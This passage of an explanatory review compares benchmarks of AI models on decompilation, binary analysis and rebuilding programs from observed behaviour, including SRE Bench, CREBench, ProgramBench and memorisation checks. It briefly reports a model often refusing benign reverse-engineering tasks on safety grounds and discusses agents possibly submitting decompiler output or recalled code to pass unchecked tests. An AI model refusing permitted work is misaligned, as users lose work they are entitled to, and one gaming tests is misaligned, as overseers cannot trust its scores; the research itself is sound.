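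These results are little evidence of how models would do on large programs, because HumanEval's exercises are short. The exercises have also been public since 2021, so the models may have seen them before. Tan and colleagues also collected about 60,000 functions from GitHub projects created in 2025, which the models were less likely to have seen, but for those they report only how readable the output was and how closely it resembled the original text.

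One of their examples shows why that is a poor substitute. The original function checks whether every bit in a block of memory is set to 1. GPT-4.1 mini's version has sensible names but leaves out the final check and returns "true" instead. Tan and colleagues regard their own model's version as correct, but it reads memory one byte at a time where the original reads four, so its final check covers only a quarter of the data it should.

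### Readable code that does the wrong thing

Liu and colleagues found the same problem in conventional decompilers. One of their test functions takes five numbers and returns the position of the first that is zero or negative. The decompiler Angr turned it into a chain of conditions that is easier to follow than the original, but declared the numbers unsigned, so the function treats a negative input as a large positive one and returns the wrong position. Ghidra's version is ugly, with one result written as `(0 < e) + 4`, but it handles negative numbers correctly.

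They therefore scored five decompilers in three ways, using 240 small functions compiled into 640 executables:

- Readability: three language models compared the output with the original source code and rated it out of 10.
- Recompilability: a language model had up to 50 rounds to repair the output until it compiled into a new executable.
- Functionality: the researchers ran the original and the new executable and compared what they did.

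IDA Pro did best overall, but its scores differed greatly between the three measures. Its average readability score was about 5.7 out of 10. When the language model GLM-4.7 did the repairs, 445 of IDA Pro's 640 outputs compiled. Of those, only 15 printed exactly what the original printed, and another 117 matched in part.

The last figure makes the decompiler look worse than it is. Each executable bundles about 30 of the test functions, so one faulty function is enough to prevent an exact match. Where the researchers could trace individual functions, 83.3% of IDA's versions gave the same results as the originals. If each function independently had that chance of being right, all 30 would be right only about 0.4% of the time. ProgramBench's resolved score is harsh for the same reason. Some errors may also come from the repairs, since the repairing model could write simple stand-ins for missing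 functions.

Decompiled code can be less readable but more functional. The highest level of optimisation produced the least readable output but the most faithful behaviour. Code from the compiler Clang was slightly less readable after decompilation than code from GCC, but 2.6 times as likely to behave correctly.

### Questions about a program

Other benchmarks ask what a program does instead of asking for its code. BinMetric, which Shang, Chen and colleagues, in *BinMetric*, presented in 2025, contains 1,000 questions about 20 open-source C projects. Three of the projects, SQLite, FFmpeg and zstd, are also in ProgramBench. The questions are of six kinds:

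| Task | Questions | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Decompile a function | 250 | Similarity to the original code |
| Recover a function's name, inputs and output type | 250 | Similarity to the original text |
| Summarise a function in words | 250 | Similarity to a reference summary |
| Write machine instructions for a described purpose | 100 | Whether the program compiles and works |
| Name the kind of algorithm | 80 | Correct or incorrect |
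| Reconstruct a call to another function | 70 | Similarity to the original text |

GPT-4 named the right kind of algorithm in 83.75% of cases but scored only 9.6 out of 100 on reconstructing calls. These scores are out of date, since the GPT-4 version is from June 2023 and the other models are about as old. The models also had to answer each question in one go, without tools.

Grading by text similarity is a weakness that newer models would not remove. On the task of writing machine instructions, the smaller Llama 2 model had the highest text similarity, yet none of its programs worked. On the summary task, a model could lose points for describing a function accurately but in different words from the reference summary, which ChatGPT wrote and people then checked.

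*CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this by asking for answers that a computer can check. Each program encrypts whatever the user types and accepts it only if the result matches a stored value. Much like with the password program, black-box access isn't enough to find the right input. But the executable contains the encryption key, or the means to generate it, so a model that understands the code can work backwards from the stored value to the input.

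The benchmark has 432 challenges, one for each combination of 48 encryption methods, three ways of handling the key and three levels of difficulty. The model receives the executable and Ghidra's decompiled code. It earns 25 points each for naming the encryption method, finding the key, writing Python code that encrypts the same way, and recovering the secret input.

In April 2026 GPT-5.4 did best, with an average of 64.0 points. It recovered the secret input in 59% of challenges, counting the best of three attempts. Models often mistook an unfamiliar method for a famous one. GPT-5.4 mini, for instance, wrongly answered AES, the most widely used encryption standard, 306 times. Some models recovered the secret without writing a complete copy of the program's encryption code, so a correct answer can require less understanding than a full rebuild.

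A team of three human experts scored 92.2, but they worked only on 48 challenges at the hardest level, while GPT-5.4's average covers all three levels. The models did worse as difficulty rose, so the gap on those 48 was probably wider than 28 points. But the experts could look things up online and had up to two hours per challenge, while each model attempt ended after 30 rounds of commands.

### SRE Bench: programs that no model has seen

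CREBench uses public encryption methods and small programs. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, wanted larger programs that a model could not recognise. Specialists spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 programs, averaging about 16,900 lines, and the team keeps them private. Vals AI, a company that tests models, co-developed the benchmark and hosts its results. The benchmark's page still used the name *ReverseEngBench* (Vals AI, 2026) in August, but the name had changed to SRE Bench by September.

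The programs fall into five groups, and each group has its own kind of task:

- Compression: the program can only compress files, and the model has to write the matching decompressor.
- Network communication: the model writes a program that can talk to a server in an unknown, encrypted format.
- Games: the model finds hidden features that never appear in normal play and shows how to trigger them.
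- Imitation malware: the model writes a tool that undoes the program's harmless changes without damaging the user's files.
- Device software: the model gains control of a simulated chip.

Different compiler settings and protections turn the 19 programs into 262 executables, with six tasks for each. Automatic graders check whether the solution works, not whether it resembles the source code. The model can use disassemblers, decompilers and debuggers (tools for pausing a program and examining its memory), and has up to 500 steps and six hours. It runs in mini-SWE-agent, the same scaffold that ProgramBench uses.

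| Model | Executables graded, of 262 | Average tasks solved, of 6 | All six solved, share of graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 5.55 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 3.69 | 31.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 2.58 | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 1.91 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 1.02 | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 262 | 0.85 | 0.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.45 | 0.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0.21 | 0% |

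The percentages leave out runs that produced nothing to grade. GPT-6 Astra often refused on safety grounds. If those runs counted as failures, its 149 complete solutions would be 57% of all executables. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) does count them as failures.

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff co-wrote the paper, also ran their models internally without safety restrictions or spending limits. GPT-6 Astra completely solved 88.0% of the executables on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 82.1% and 98.1%. The four-attempt rates apply only if someone can tell which attempt is right. For 69 executables, GPT-6 Astra's four attempts included both correct and incorrect solutions, and a real user would have no grader to choose between them.

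GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8% on the first attempt at medium effort and 55.8% at maximum, so a low score on this kind of test may reflect the effort setting as much as the model.

Spence and colleagues compiled each program in several ways, so they could also measure what makes an executable hard to read. Optimisation hardly affected the scores of the four strongest models, although it had greatly reduced Claude Sonnet 4's score on Decompile-Bench, where that model worked without tools. Removing function names lowered the four weakest models' scores by between 50% and 71% but did not lower GPT-6 Astra's. The weaker models apparently relied on names to guess what the code was for.

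Many commercial programs and much malware have protections that interfere with debuggers and hide or scramble the code until it runs. Adding such protections cut Claude Fable 5.1's average from 5.33 tasks to 0.32 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 0.1.

A separate experiment supports the decision to write new programs. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both fully solved every version of a lightly modified gzip, a well-known compression program, for under $3 each. On the benchmark's own compressor, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of eight versions and GPT-5.5 solved three, at ten or more times the cost. That compressor is also more complicated than gzip, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the models remembering gzip. Both models also solved every version of another new compressor, which has only 1,100 lines, so being new does not by itself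 make a program hard.

### Reading code and running it

In the width check at the start of this section, a model reading the machine code can learn both limits from five instructions, but it has to find them among many thousands of others and understand the unsigned comparison. A model with black-box access gets plain answers, but it has to suspect that there is an upper limit before it can search for it. If it knows that a width of 80 works and 1,000,000 does not, finding the exact limit by halving the range each time takes about 20 probes.

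In binary analysis, the model has all the information but must work through low-level detail to infer what the code is for. In a rebuilding task, the program's behaviour is easy to read, but the model sees it only piece by piece and has to come up with things worth trying. Both tasks involve forming a guess and checking it, and a model that can read the code may also run the program to test its interpretation. In CREBench, successful runs typically used a debugger sparingly, to confirm something specific, while failed runs more often got stuck in long debugging sessions.

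Benchmark scores suggest that binary analysis is also a different skill from coding to a specification. Claude Opus 5 clearly beat GPT-5.6 Sol on NL2Repo-Bench but solved about half as many tasks as Sol on SRE Bench. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on NL2Repo-Bench but solved a fifth as many tasks as GPT-5.5 on SRE Bench. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, including their scaffolds, but a general ranking of coding ability would not predict these reversals.

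There is less comparable evidence for rebuilding. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 have results on both ProgramBench and SRE Bench, and Fable 5.1 scores higher on each, but two models are too few to show whether models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the other.

### Why rebuilding benchmarks ban these tools

If agents in ProgramBench could read the executable, they could submit repaired decompiler output as their own source code. The hidden tests check only behaviour, so they would not detect this. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such a submission would seldom be perfect, but it could pass many tests. The score would then depend partly on the quality of the decompiler, and the model would have much less need to explore the program or design a new one.

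ProgramBench's ban on reading the machine code arguably removes most of what professionals call reverse engineering. Spence and colleagues use the term for recovering a program's meaning from its machine code, and they classify ProgramBench separately, as a test of reimplementing behaviour. Vals AI found that agents used disassembly and decompilation in nearly every SRE Bench run, whether they scored well or badly. The phrase "reverse-engineering benchmark" in ProgramBench's own prompt therefore wrongly suggests that it is comparable to tests such as SRE Bench.

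This complaint is largely right about the name but weaker about the task, because professionals also probe systems from outside. SRE Bench's own device tasks begin that way, with a budget of 5,000 commands per session. Someone who has to replace an online service may have no executable to read. Compaq's clean-room rule is also a professional precedent for the ban.

The objection matters most when people use rebuilding scores to judge security risks. In spring 2026 GPT-5.4 did not resolve or almost resolve any ProgramBench task, yet it recovered the secret input in most of CREBench's challenges. CREBench's programs were far smaller, averaging about 526 lines, so the results do not show that reading code is easier than probing. But anyone judging by the ProgramBench score would have badly underestimated how well GPT-5.4 could analyse an unfamiliar executable.

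## Experiments that separate finding out behaviour from writing code

When a model fails a test, it may have missed a behaviour or coded it badly, and the failure does not show which. Comparing whole benchmarks does not show this either, because they differ in too many ways at once. A few experiments from 2025 and 2026 come closer to separating the two causes. Some keep the tasks the same and change how the model learns what to build, and others separately check what it has learned.

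### SpecFirst: one agent investigates, another writes the code

SpecFirst, a method that Chen and colleagues published in July 2026, divides each ProgramBench task between two agents. The first agent receives the executable and its documentation but doesn't write the new program. It runs the executable with inputs at the limits of what the program accepts, causes errors on purpose, combines options, and compares the outputs of nearly identical inputs. It records what it learns in a specification with six headings: overview, command-line options, input, output format, error patterns and edge cases. It stops when it judges the specification complete or reaches ProgramBench's usual limits on steps and time.

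The second agent starts afresh, without the first agent's command history. It receives the specification, the documentation and the executable, and writes the program.

Chen and colleagues compared this arrangement with a single agent that does everything, using four models on all 200 tasks. The same model played both roles, and the coding agent used the same scaffold in both conditions. The table gives the average share of hidden tests passed.

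| Model | Single agent | SpecFirst | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 7.2 | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 3.9 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 59.0% | 65.1% | 6.1 | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | 2.7 | 6.9% |

The paper's summary quotes relative gains, which look larger than the gains in percentage points. GPT-5.5's score rose 6.1 points from 59.0%, a relative gain of 10.4%. All four gains are statistically significant, but the method lowered scores on some tasks. GPT-5.5 did better on 150 tasks and worse on 38, and the other models each did worse on between 58 and 69.

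With SpecFirst, GPT-5.5 passed at least 95% of the tests on 13 programs (6.5%), compared with three (1.5%) without it. Its average rose most on the 29 hardest programs, from 30.8% to 40.0%. The other three models gained least on those programs. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, improved by 7.7 points on the easiest programs and by 0.9 on the hardest.

To measure how much of each program the agents had explored, Chen and colleagues recorded which lines of the original source code ran during the probes. The single GPT-5.5 agent reached 55.1% of the lines, and the two SpecFirst agents together reached 60.3%, a gain of 5.2 points. An agent can run a line without noticing what it does, so these figures don't measure how much the agents understood.

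With the specification, the second agent typically spent two to nine steps orienting itself before it began to write, while the single agent spent 11 to 20 steps probing. The second agent's finished programs were 7% to 29% longer than the single agent's, depending on the model.

The layout of the specification seems to matter little. In a smaller trial on 50 tasks, GPT-5.4 mini scored 62.6% with the six headings, 61.7% with a more formal template, and 60.7% with a layout of the agent's own choosing. Without a specification it scored 55.9%, far above its 39.1% on the full benchmark, so the 50 tasks do not seem typical.

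### How a rebuild of gomplate lost six groups of functions

One reason a written specification might help is that agents forget what they have found. The clearest example is gomplate, the program for filling in text templates. A user can type

```
gomplate -i 'the answer is: {{ mul 6 7 }}'
```

and gomplate replaces the part in braces with 42. Functions such as `mul` belong to groups called namespaces, which cover mathematics, networking, encryption and much else. The short introductory file gives a few examples and refers readers to a website for the rest, which the agent cannot visit.

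GPT-5.5, working alone, left out six of these namespaces. At step 4 it obtained the full list and how to call the functions, but the names `aws`, `gcp`, `sockaddr`, `semver`, `sprig` and `cidr` never appeared again in the remaining 25 steps. The finished program has 17 other namespaces and fails 126 tests because those six are missing. The agent had found out that the functions existed but never tried to write them, so neither probing nor coding ability caused the failure.

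The smaller Qwen model made a different mistake with the same program. At steps 4 and 5 it read the correct definition of `Seq`, a function that takes whole numbers and returns a list of whole numbers. It first wrote the function at step 57 and left out the number types. Over the next 140 steps it reworked the mathematics namespace five times without rereading the definition, and it repeated the error each time. In the end, 25 of the 43 tests involving `Seq` failed.

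This model also explored too little. It mostly tried functions that the introductory file mentions, and left whole namespaces largely untested.

A specification file can help with all three problems. An agent that only investigates has more reason to explore widely, and the coding agent can look up a definition at step 57 instead of relying on what it read at step 4. The first agent's file for gomplate lists functions by namespace and shows which options cannot be combined.

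### Failures that remain with a specification

Chen and colleagues then examined 50 failed tests, chosen at random across the four models. For each one they compared the test, the specification and the code.

| Cause of the failure | Tests, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The specification was right, but the code did something else | 26 |
| The specification was too vague | 13 |
| The specification left the behaviour out | 5 |
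| The specification was wrong | 2 |
| The testing environment caused the failure | 4 |

In one kind of coding failure, the program listed a subcommand in its help text but rejected it. In another, the program accepted an option that had no effect. A typical vague specification said that invalid input causes an error but omitted the exit code. The second agent chose 1, but the test required 2.

In the sample of 50 tests, coding faults caused 52% of the failures and faults in the specification caused 40%. The margin of error on each figure is about 14 percentage points, so the sample doesn't establish which cause is more common. It also covers only failures that remained after a dedicated investigation, so missing information probably causes a larger share of an ordinary single agent's failures.

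### What SpecFirst cannot separate

The second agent can still run the executable. Its own probes reached 31.2% of the source lines with GPT-5.5. With the smaller Qwen model, they reached 51.3%, slightly more than the single agent's 49.2%. The scores therefore don't measure how well a model codes from the specification alone.

Models write the specifications in SpecFirst, so the specifications are only as good as those models. SpecFirst has no condition in which the agent gets a complete and correct specification but no executable. If GPT-5.5 passed 90% of the tests under that condition, most of its current failures would come from not knowing what to build, whereas if it passed 65%, most would come from writing the code.

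The first agent also adds computation. With GPT-5.5, the average cost per task rose from $2.54 to $5.85, and the investigation alone cost more than the single agent's entire run. For the other models, the total cost rose by about half. A single agent given the same extra budget might have improved as much.

Chen and colleagues reject this explanation. None of their single agents reached the 1,000-step limit, and the median run ended after 22 to 177 steps, depending on the model. They conclude that "simply allocating more compute would not help".

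The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a higher limit would change nothing. The agents might still benefit from more work if something made them continue. On ProgramBench's May leaderboard, GPT-5.5 almost resolved 27 tasks at "xhigh" effort, twice as many as SpecFirst did at "high". This gives some reason to think more work could help, though other differences between the two setups may have contributed.

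### Two tests of whether more computation helps

*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems on the same ProgramBench tasks, using the same models and budgets of 400, 800 and 1,200 model calls. In both systems, a controller assigns work to coding agents, called workers, and decides when to stop, but the two controllers make these decisions differently.

Under direct control, it chooses each action in a single step, using the whole history of the run. Under what the paper calls meta-reasoning, it first assesses what the run has established, then proposes next actions, weighs them against the remaining budget, and assigns the chosen work along with any earlier results the worker needs. It keeps a short summary of progress and stores the full results separately so it can look them up.

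| Model and type of control | 400 calls | 1,200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, direct control | about 64% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.5, meta-reasoning | 64.1% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct control | 62.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, meta-reasoning | 56.6% | 67.2% |

Under direct control, GPT-5.5 performed as Chen and colleagues would predict. It used only about 18% of the 1,200 calls, and the larger budget made no difference. Under meta-reasoning, it used most of its budget and gained more than seven points. For comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 57.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 58.0% in Codex.

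Working for longer is not enough by itself. Under direct control, Opus 4.8 gained only 2.6 points when it roughly doubled the calls it made, from 376 to 768. Meta-reasoning also has a drawback, since the controller's own calls count towards the budget. With 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored six points lower with meta-reasoning than under direct control.

Dahal and colleagues did not grade the intermediate versions of the ProgramBench rebuilds, so their results do not show whether the extra work improved the agents' knowledge of the programs or the code they wrote. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering that in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. A lead agent running GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort could pass work to worker agents running the same model. In some conditions, the lead's instructions allowed it to use the workers for only one stage of the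 job. The figures below are averages over three runs of all 200 tasks, in which the lead could keep working while the workers were busy.

| Setup | Average share of tests passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, minimal instructions | 52.1% | $0.24 |
| One agent, told to plan, write and check | 57.7% | $0.38 |
| Team, workers only write code | 59.3% | $0.84 |
| Team, workers only check the result | 59.1% | $1.15 |
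| Team, workers only explore and plan | 63.6% | $1.24 |
| Team, workers do all three | 63.2% | $2.55 |

The teams whose workers only checked and those whose workers only explored cost almost the same. Compared with the single agent that had full instructions, checking added 1.4 points and exploring added 5.9. When the lead had to wait for its workers to finish, exploring still added more, at 5.7 points against 2.3. SpecFirst lacks this control for cost. Contrary to Chen and colleagues' claim, extra computation raises the score, but it raises it much more when agents use it to investigate the program before writing code, which is the main idea behind SpecFirst.

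The first two rows show that better instructions alone added 5.6 points for 14 cents per task, nearly as much as SpecFirst added for GPT-5.5. Telling a single agent to investigate first might therefore achieve part of SpecFirst's effect, although the models and effort settings differ.

Samway and colleagues also tried workers running Luna, a much cheaper model, under a Sol lead. The team scored 60.5% when the Luna workers explored. When they wrote the code, it scored 56.3%, less than the single Sol agent with full instructions. Increasing the number of Luna explorers from two to 16 raised their total runs of the reference program from 15 to 109 per task and added 2.2 points to the score, while adding coders or checkers beyond four did not help. A weaker model can apparently still collect useful observations for a stronger one, even when having it write the code lowers the score.

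"Exploring and planning" includes working out a design, so the comparison does not isolate probing. But on a small version of Commit0, where the agent already has the library's skeleton and its tests, workers instead helped most by writing code. This is what you would expect if finding out the behaviour were the main obstacle in ProgramBench, but it is weak evidence because there were only 16 tasks and the models could already solve most of them.

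Teams did not help every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored no higher with workers in any arrangement, and sometimes scored four points lower, while costing roughly twice as much. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely used its workers unless its instructions strongly encouraged it to.

### CodeARC: single functions and a limited number of questions

When a model rebuilds a whole program, it is hard to tell what it could have known at any moment. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses short functions instead, which makes this possible to track. It takes 1,114 Python functions, averaging 9.5 lines, from HumanEval and two similar collections, and removes their descriptions. The model has to reproduce each function from its behaviour alone.

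The model starts with ten examples of inputs and outputs. It can then choose further inputs, up to a total of 30 examples, and can submit a finished function to an automatic checker up to twice. The checker searches for an input on which the submission and the hidden function differ, and if it finds one, shows it to the model. Choosing an input is what Angluin calls a membership query, and submitting a function is an equivalence query, except that the checker may miss a difference.

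OpenAI's o3-mini did best of 18 models, with 52.7% of functions correct. It got 59.5% when it could also see the function's original name, such as `is_palindrome`, which is a very short specification.

Wei and colleagues also report how o3-mini's first submissions fared, over both versions of the benchmark:

- 38.9% passed the checker.
- 28.7% reproduced all ten starting examples but differed from the hidden function elsewhere.
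- 32.4% failed at least one of the ten starting examples.

In the second group, the starting examples were not enough to identify the function, and the model had not made the queries that would have exposed its error. In the third group, it already had evidence that its answer was wrong, but had either failed to find the pattern or found it and written faulty code. For these small functions, the two kinds of failure were about equally common.

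The checker's counterexamples helped the models more than being allowed to request more examples. Revising after a failed check raised o3-mini's success rate from 38.9% to 56.1% over both versions. Raising the number of examples it could request from ten to 30 increased the final rate by only 4.8 points, and it requested only about 16 on average when 30 were available. These models, like the ProgramBench agents, tended to stop querying while their answers were still wrong.

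In one case, the hidden function checked whether all the items in a list were different. It put the items into a set, a Python structure that cannot hold certain kinds of item, so it stopped with an error when the list contained one. The model's version compared the items in pairs, which gave the right answer but did not produce this error. After the checker supplied a list containing such an item, the model rewrote its function with a set. A specification would probably not have mentioned this error.

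CodeARC could easily have included the condition missing from SpecFirst, since the collections its functions come from include written descriptions. Giving the same models those descriptions instead of the examples would have shown how often they can write each function when told what it should do. The best models of that period already solved most of HumanEval from its descriptions, but HumanEval supplies only 78 of CodeARC's 1,114 functions, and most of the others come from a harder collection.

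### Specifications that arrive in pieces

In the gomplate example, the agent lost information it had already found. This can also happen when a person supplies the information a little at a time. Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured this in *When the Specification Emerges*, where the agent had no executable to probe. They divided the methods of 20 machine-learning papers from 2025 into 371 components that a grader could check. In one condition, a coding agent received the complete paper at the start. In the other, it never saw the paper and instead received about 60 requests that started from a vague idea and gradually revealed the same design.

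A language model scored each component from 0 (absent) to 4 (faithful to the paper), and agreed closely with two human graders on a sample. The researchers also measured reuse, the share of functions and classes in the separate modules that the final, combined program actually used. The overall score gives the two equal weight:

score = ½ × (average component score ÷ 4) + ½ × reuse

| Agent and condition | Component score | Reuse | Overall score |
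|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, gradual | 2.72 | 0.149 | 0.414 |
| Claude Code, complete | 3.03 | 0.303 | 0.530 |
| Codex, gradual | 3.24 | 0.148 | 0.479 |
| Codex, complete | 3.25 | 0.289 | 0.550 |

Claude Code scored higher overall with the complete specification on 16 of the 20 papers, and Codex did so on 14. Missing information explains little of this difference, because an audit found that an agent could have worked out 358 of the 371 components from the requests. Codex implemented the individual components equally well in both conditions. Almost all of its drop in score came from reuse, meaning that it wrote the components but often failed to connect them.

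Forgetting is only one possible cause. The gradual requests changed the design, so an agent may have been left with early modules that no longer fitted. Such modules would lower the reuse figure even if the agent remembered everything. The complete condition also supplied the paper's text, which explains the method more fully than a series of requests does.

Yan and colleagues then added an external record of the design decisions and the code's structure, and showed the agent a summary of it before each request. With Claude Code, this recovered 90% of the lost faithfulness and raised the number of fully faithful components from 118 to 181. The record plays much the same role in a long conversation as the specification file does in SpecFirst. Its success makes it more plausible that SpecFirst helps partly by preserving information, as well as by finding more of it.

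### GameReplica: copying a game from the screen

Unlike the experiments described so far, *GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asks the agent directly what it has learned and grades the answer. It uses 25 browser games, including Sokoban, Connect Four and the Tower of Hanoi, each at five levels of difficulty. The agent can click, press keys, restart the game and take screenshots, but it receives no documentation and cannot see the code. Within two hours it must produce a playable copy and a list of the game's rules.

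Language models score the agent's list of rules and the rules its code implements against a reference list. They also score the appearance of the copy.

| Model | Rules listed | Rules implemented | Appearance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.2% | 67.4% | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6% | 39.4% | 62.8% | 43.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.0% | 22.6% | 45.0% | 27.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6% | 13.6% | 31.3% | 17.8% |
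| Kimi K3 | 4.2% | 7.6% | 26.4% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 1.1% | 3.6% | 7.2% | 4.0% |

If the agents understood the rules but had trouble coding them, the first column should be higher than the second, but it is lower for every model. The list probably understates what the agents knew, since an agent cannot deliberately implement a rule it has not discovered, so the result does not prove that finding the rules is the harder part. An agent may also get a rule right without thinking about it, for example by representing the board so that pieces cannot move off the edge. The scoring also differs slightly, since the list can earn half marks for a rule and the code cannot.

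The records of failed runs provide more direct evidence. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one on the same game and level, nearly always by Opus 4.8, and judged where the failed run first went wrong. It judged that the five weaker models mostly went wrong during exploration, before they had written any code for the copy. More activity was not associated with better results. Opus 4.8 contacted the game server an average of 49 times per task, and DeepSeek-Flash 288 times.

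This is less relevant to command-line programs than it first appears, because the most common exploration failure was that the agent wrote scripts to decode the screenshots pixel by pixel instead of looking at them. That accounted for 36 of the 60 failures examined for DeepSeek-Flash and 23 of 52 for Grok 4.5. These agents had trouble seeing the game, which is a different problem from not knowing what to try. All six models also ran in Claude Code, which Anthropic designed for its own models. The choice of scaffold affects scores, and Opus 4.8's average ranged from 58.2% to 71.6% across five scaffolds.

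## Checks on the benchmarks: memory, cheating and fairness

A high score on a rebuilding task tells us little unless the model worked out the program's behaviour for itself. It might have remembered the original source code from training or found a copy during the task. A low score can also mislead, if the tests depend on behaviour that no sensible investigation would reveal. ProgramBench and MirrorCode each examine all three possibilities, and outsiders have questioned some of their conclusions.

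### Programs that models have seen before

Developers train language models on large amounts of public code, and rebuilding benchmarks also take their reference programs from public code. ProgramBench's projects have a median of 2,124 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, and the most popular has 79,693. Well-known code also circulates in copies and rewritten versions, so a model's training data may include the same program many times.

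Hiding the program's name does not help much. In early trials, Yang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could sometimes identify an executable's GitHub project, usually by reading its help text. ProgramBench instructs the model to work only from what it observes, even if it recognises the program, but nobody can check whether it complies.

A model can remember a program in several ways, and some of them are useful in any programming language.

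| What the model remembers | Example from FreeBSD's `fold` | Use when writing in another language |
|---|---|---|
| The source text | The line that converts the width to a number and checks it | Only after translation |
| The design | Keep a running count of the current column | Full |
| The behaviour | Print "illegal width value" and return exit code 1 | Full |

Remembering how a program behaves is not obviously cheating, since an engineer who had used `fold` for years would rely on that knowledge too. It becomes a problem when people use the score to predict how a model would do with a program it has never seen, such as a company's own software.

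*Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026) describes a programmer's rerun of three ProgramBench tasks with a cheap DeepSeek model. In one of four attempts at cmatrix, a program that fills the terminal with falling characters, the model put the original authors' names at the top of its code. This suggests that the model remembered the original code, but it is not conclusive, because the names might also have appeared in the documentation, and a model can know who wrote a program without remembering its code.

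The same model passed 99% of the cmatrix tests in three of its four attempts, a better result than the larger models achieved in the first ProgramBench paper. The programmer thought that either models had memorised the program or the tests were too easy. Most of the tests check how cmatrix handles its options. The few animation tests check only that something happened, so a rebuild with a poor animation could pass them all.

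John Yang told Snorkel AI that cmatrix was the first program any model resolved on ProgramBench, and one of the easiest. That first success is therefore weak evidence that a model can rebuild an unfamiliar program.

### Changing the programming language

Requiring a different programming language should prevent a model from copying source code it remembers. Yang and colleagues repeated their experiment with this rule. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 scored noticeably lower, the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the other four models hardly changed.

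If copying explained most of the original scores, you would expect them all to fall. The share of rebuilds in Python rose from 36% to 51% under the rule, so the rule may have pushed some models towards a language they handle better. Yang and colleagues suggest that models are poor judges of which language suits a task.

This explanation works less well for the GPT models, because John Yang also said in the interview that they overwhelmingly prefer Python. None of the reference programs is written mainly in Python, so a model that always chose it would already have been following the rule. Some of the improvement may be due to chance, since the main results come from a single run per task.

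The experiment is also less sensitive than it looks, because exactly half of the original runs across all nine models had already used a language other than the original program's. The rule required no change in those runs, so even a loss of eight points in the other half would lower the average by only four. The drop for the two Opus models is consistent with memory, but they may also be better at writing Rust or Go than the languages they switched to.

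MirrorCode's leaderboard includes a similar check. Half of its tasks require a rare language, usually Ada, and the other half require a common one, usually Go. Programmers use Ada mainly in fields such as aviation and defence, and models have had little public Ada code to learn from.

Epoch AI's leaderboard score averages the results in the two languages, so it limits how much worse a model can do in the rare one but does not show the actual gap. Claude Fable 5 scored 64% in August. A perfect record in the common language would contribute only 50 points, so Fable 5 must have succeeded in at least 28% of its attempts in the rare one. A rate of 64% in both languages would produce the same average.

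A small true drop would show that models are not just reproducing memorised Go code, but they could still be using memorised details of the program's design or behaviour. Details of how `fold` behaves are as useful in Ada as in Go, and a model could also translate the original code from memory.

There is direct evidence that models can retain a program's logic without its wording. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared four openly available models before and after further training on a collection of code. They gave both versions of each model the opening line of a function from the collection and the code just before it, and asked them to complete the function.

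A coding agent then ran the original function and each completion on about ten sets of inputs. A function counted as "functionally memorised" if it met three conditions:

- The further-trained version's code matched the original's results on at least 80% of the inputs.
- That code did not closely resemble the original text.
- The earlier version's code fell short of the 80% mark.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three. One of these functions contained fixed values for particular cities. The further-trained model reproduced its logic in completely reorganised code and matched 80% of the results, while the earlier version wrote unrelated code and matched none.

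These percentages are small, but the test was demanding. The models saw no description of what the function should do, and the researchers had selected functions with distinctive logic. The Python functions that the largest model reproduced in different words had an average of 83 near-duplicates (similar in meaning but different in text) in its training data, compared with 14 for those it did not reproduce. Popular command-line tools probably have plenty of such near-duplicates, because many people have rewritten them.

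However, the functions were only 10 to 50 lines long, and the models completed them in their original language. The study therefore doesn't show that a model can reproduce the logic of a whole C program in Ada. Meeus and colleagues also acknowledge that further training may have improved the models' general programming ability.

A large drop in scores when models write in Ada would be equally hard to interpret, because models have seen far less Ada than Go and would probably write it less well even if they had never seen the reference program.

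### Screening for copied code

Epoch AI also screened MirrorCode's programs for memorisation. According to *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task*, an online summary of the preliminary results, the team checked whether models could reproduce the original code word for word, and excluded programs where they could. The full benchmark evidently kept some such programs, because Epoch AI reports how models did on them.

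Models rebuilt several programs that had passed the memorization screen and failed to rebuild some that showed signs of memorization. Epoch AI concludes that memorization may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them. It also expects the abilities MirrorCode measures to carry over to unfamiliar code.

If the screen is reliable, a model can rebuild a program it has not memorised and can fail on one it has. Measuring how much memorisation raises the average score would require comparing success rates on memorised and unmemorised programs of similar difficulty. A screen for exact copying would also miss most of what Meeus and colleagues found. For their largest model, comparing the text missed 92.2% of the functions they identified by running the code.

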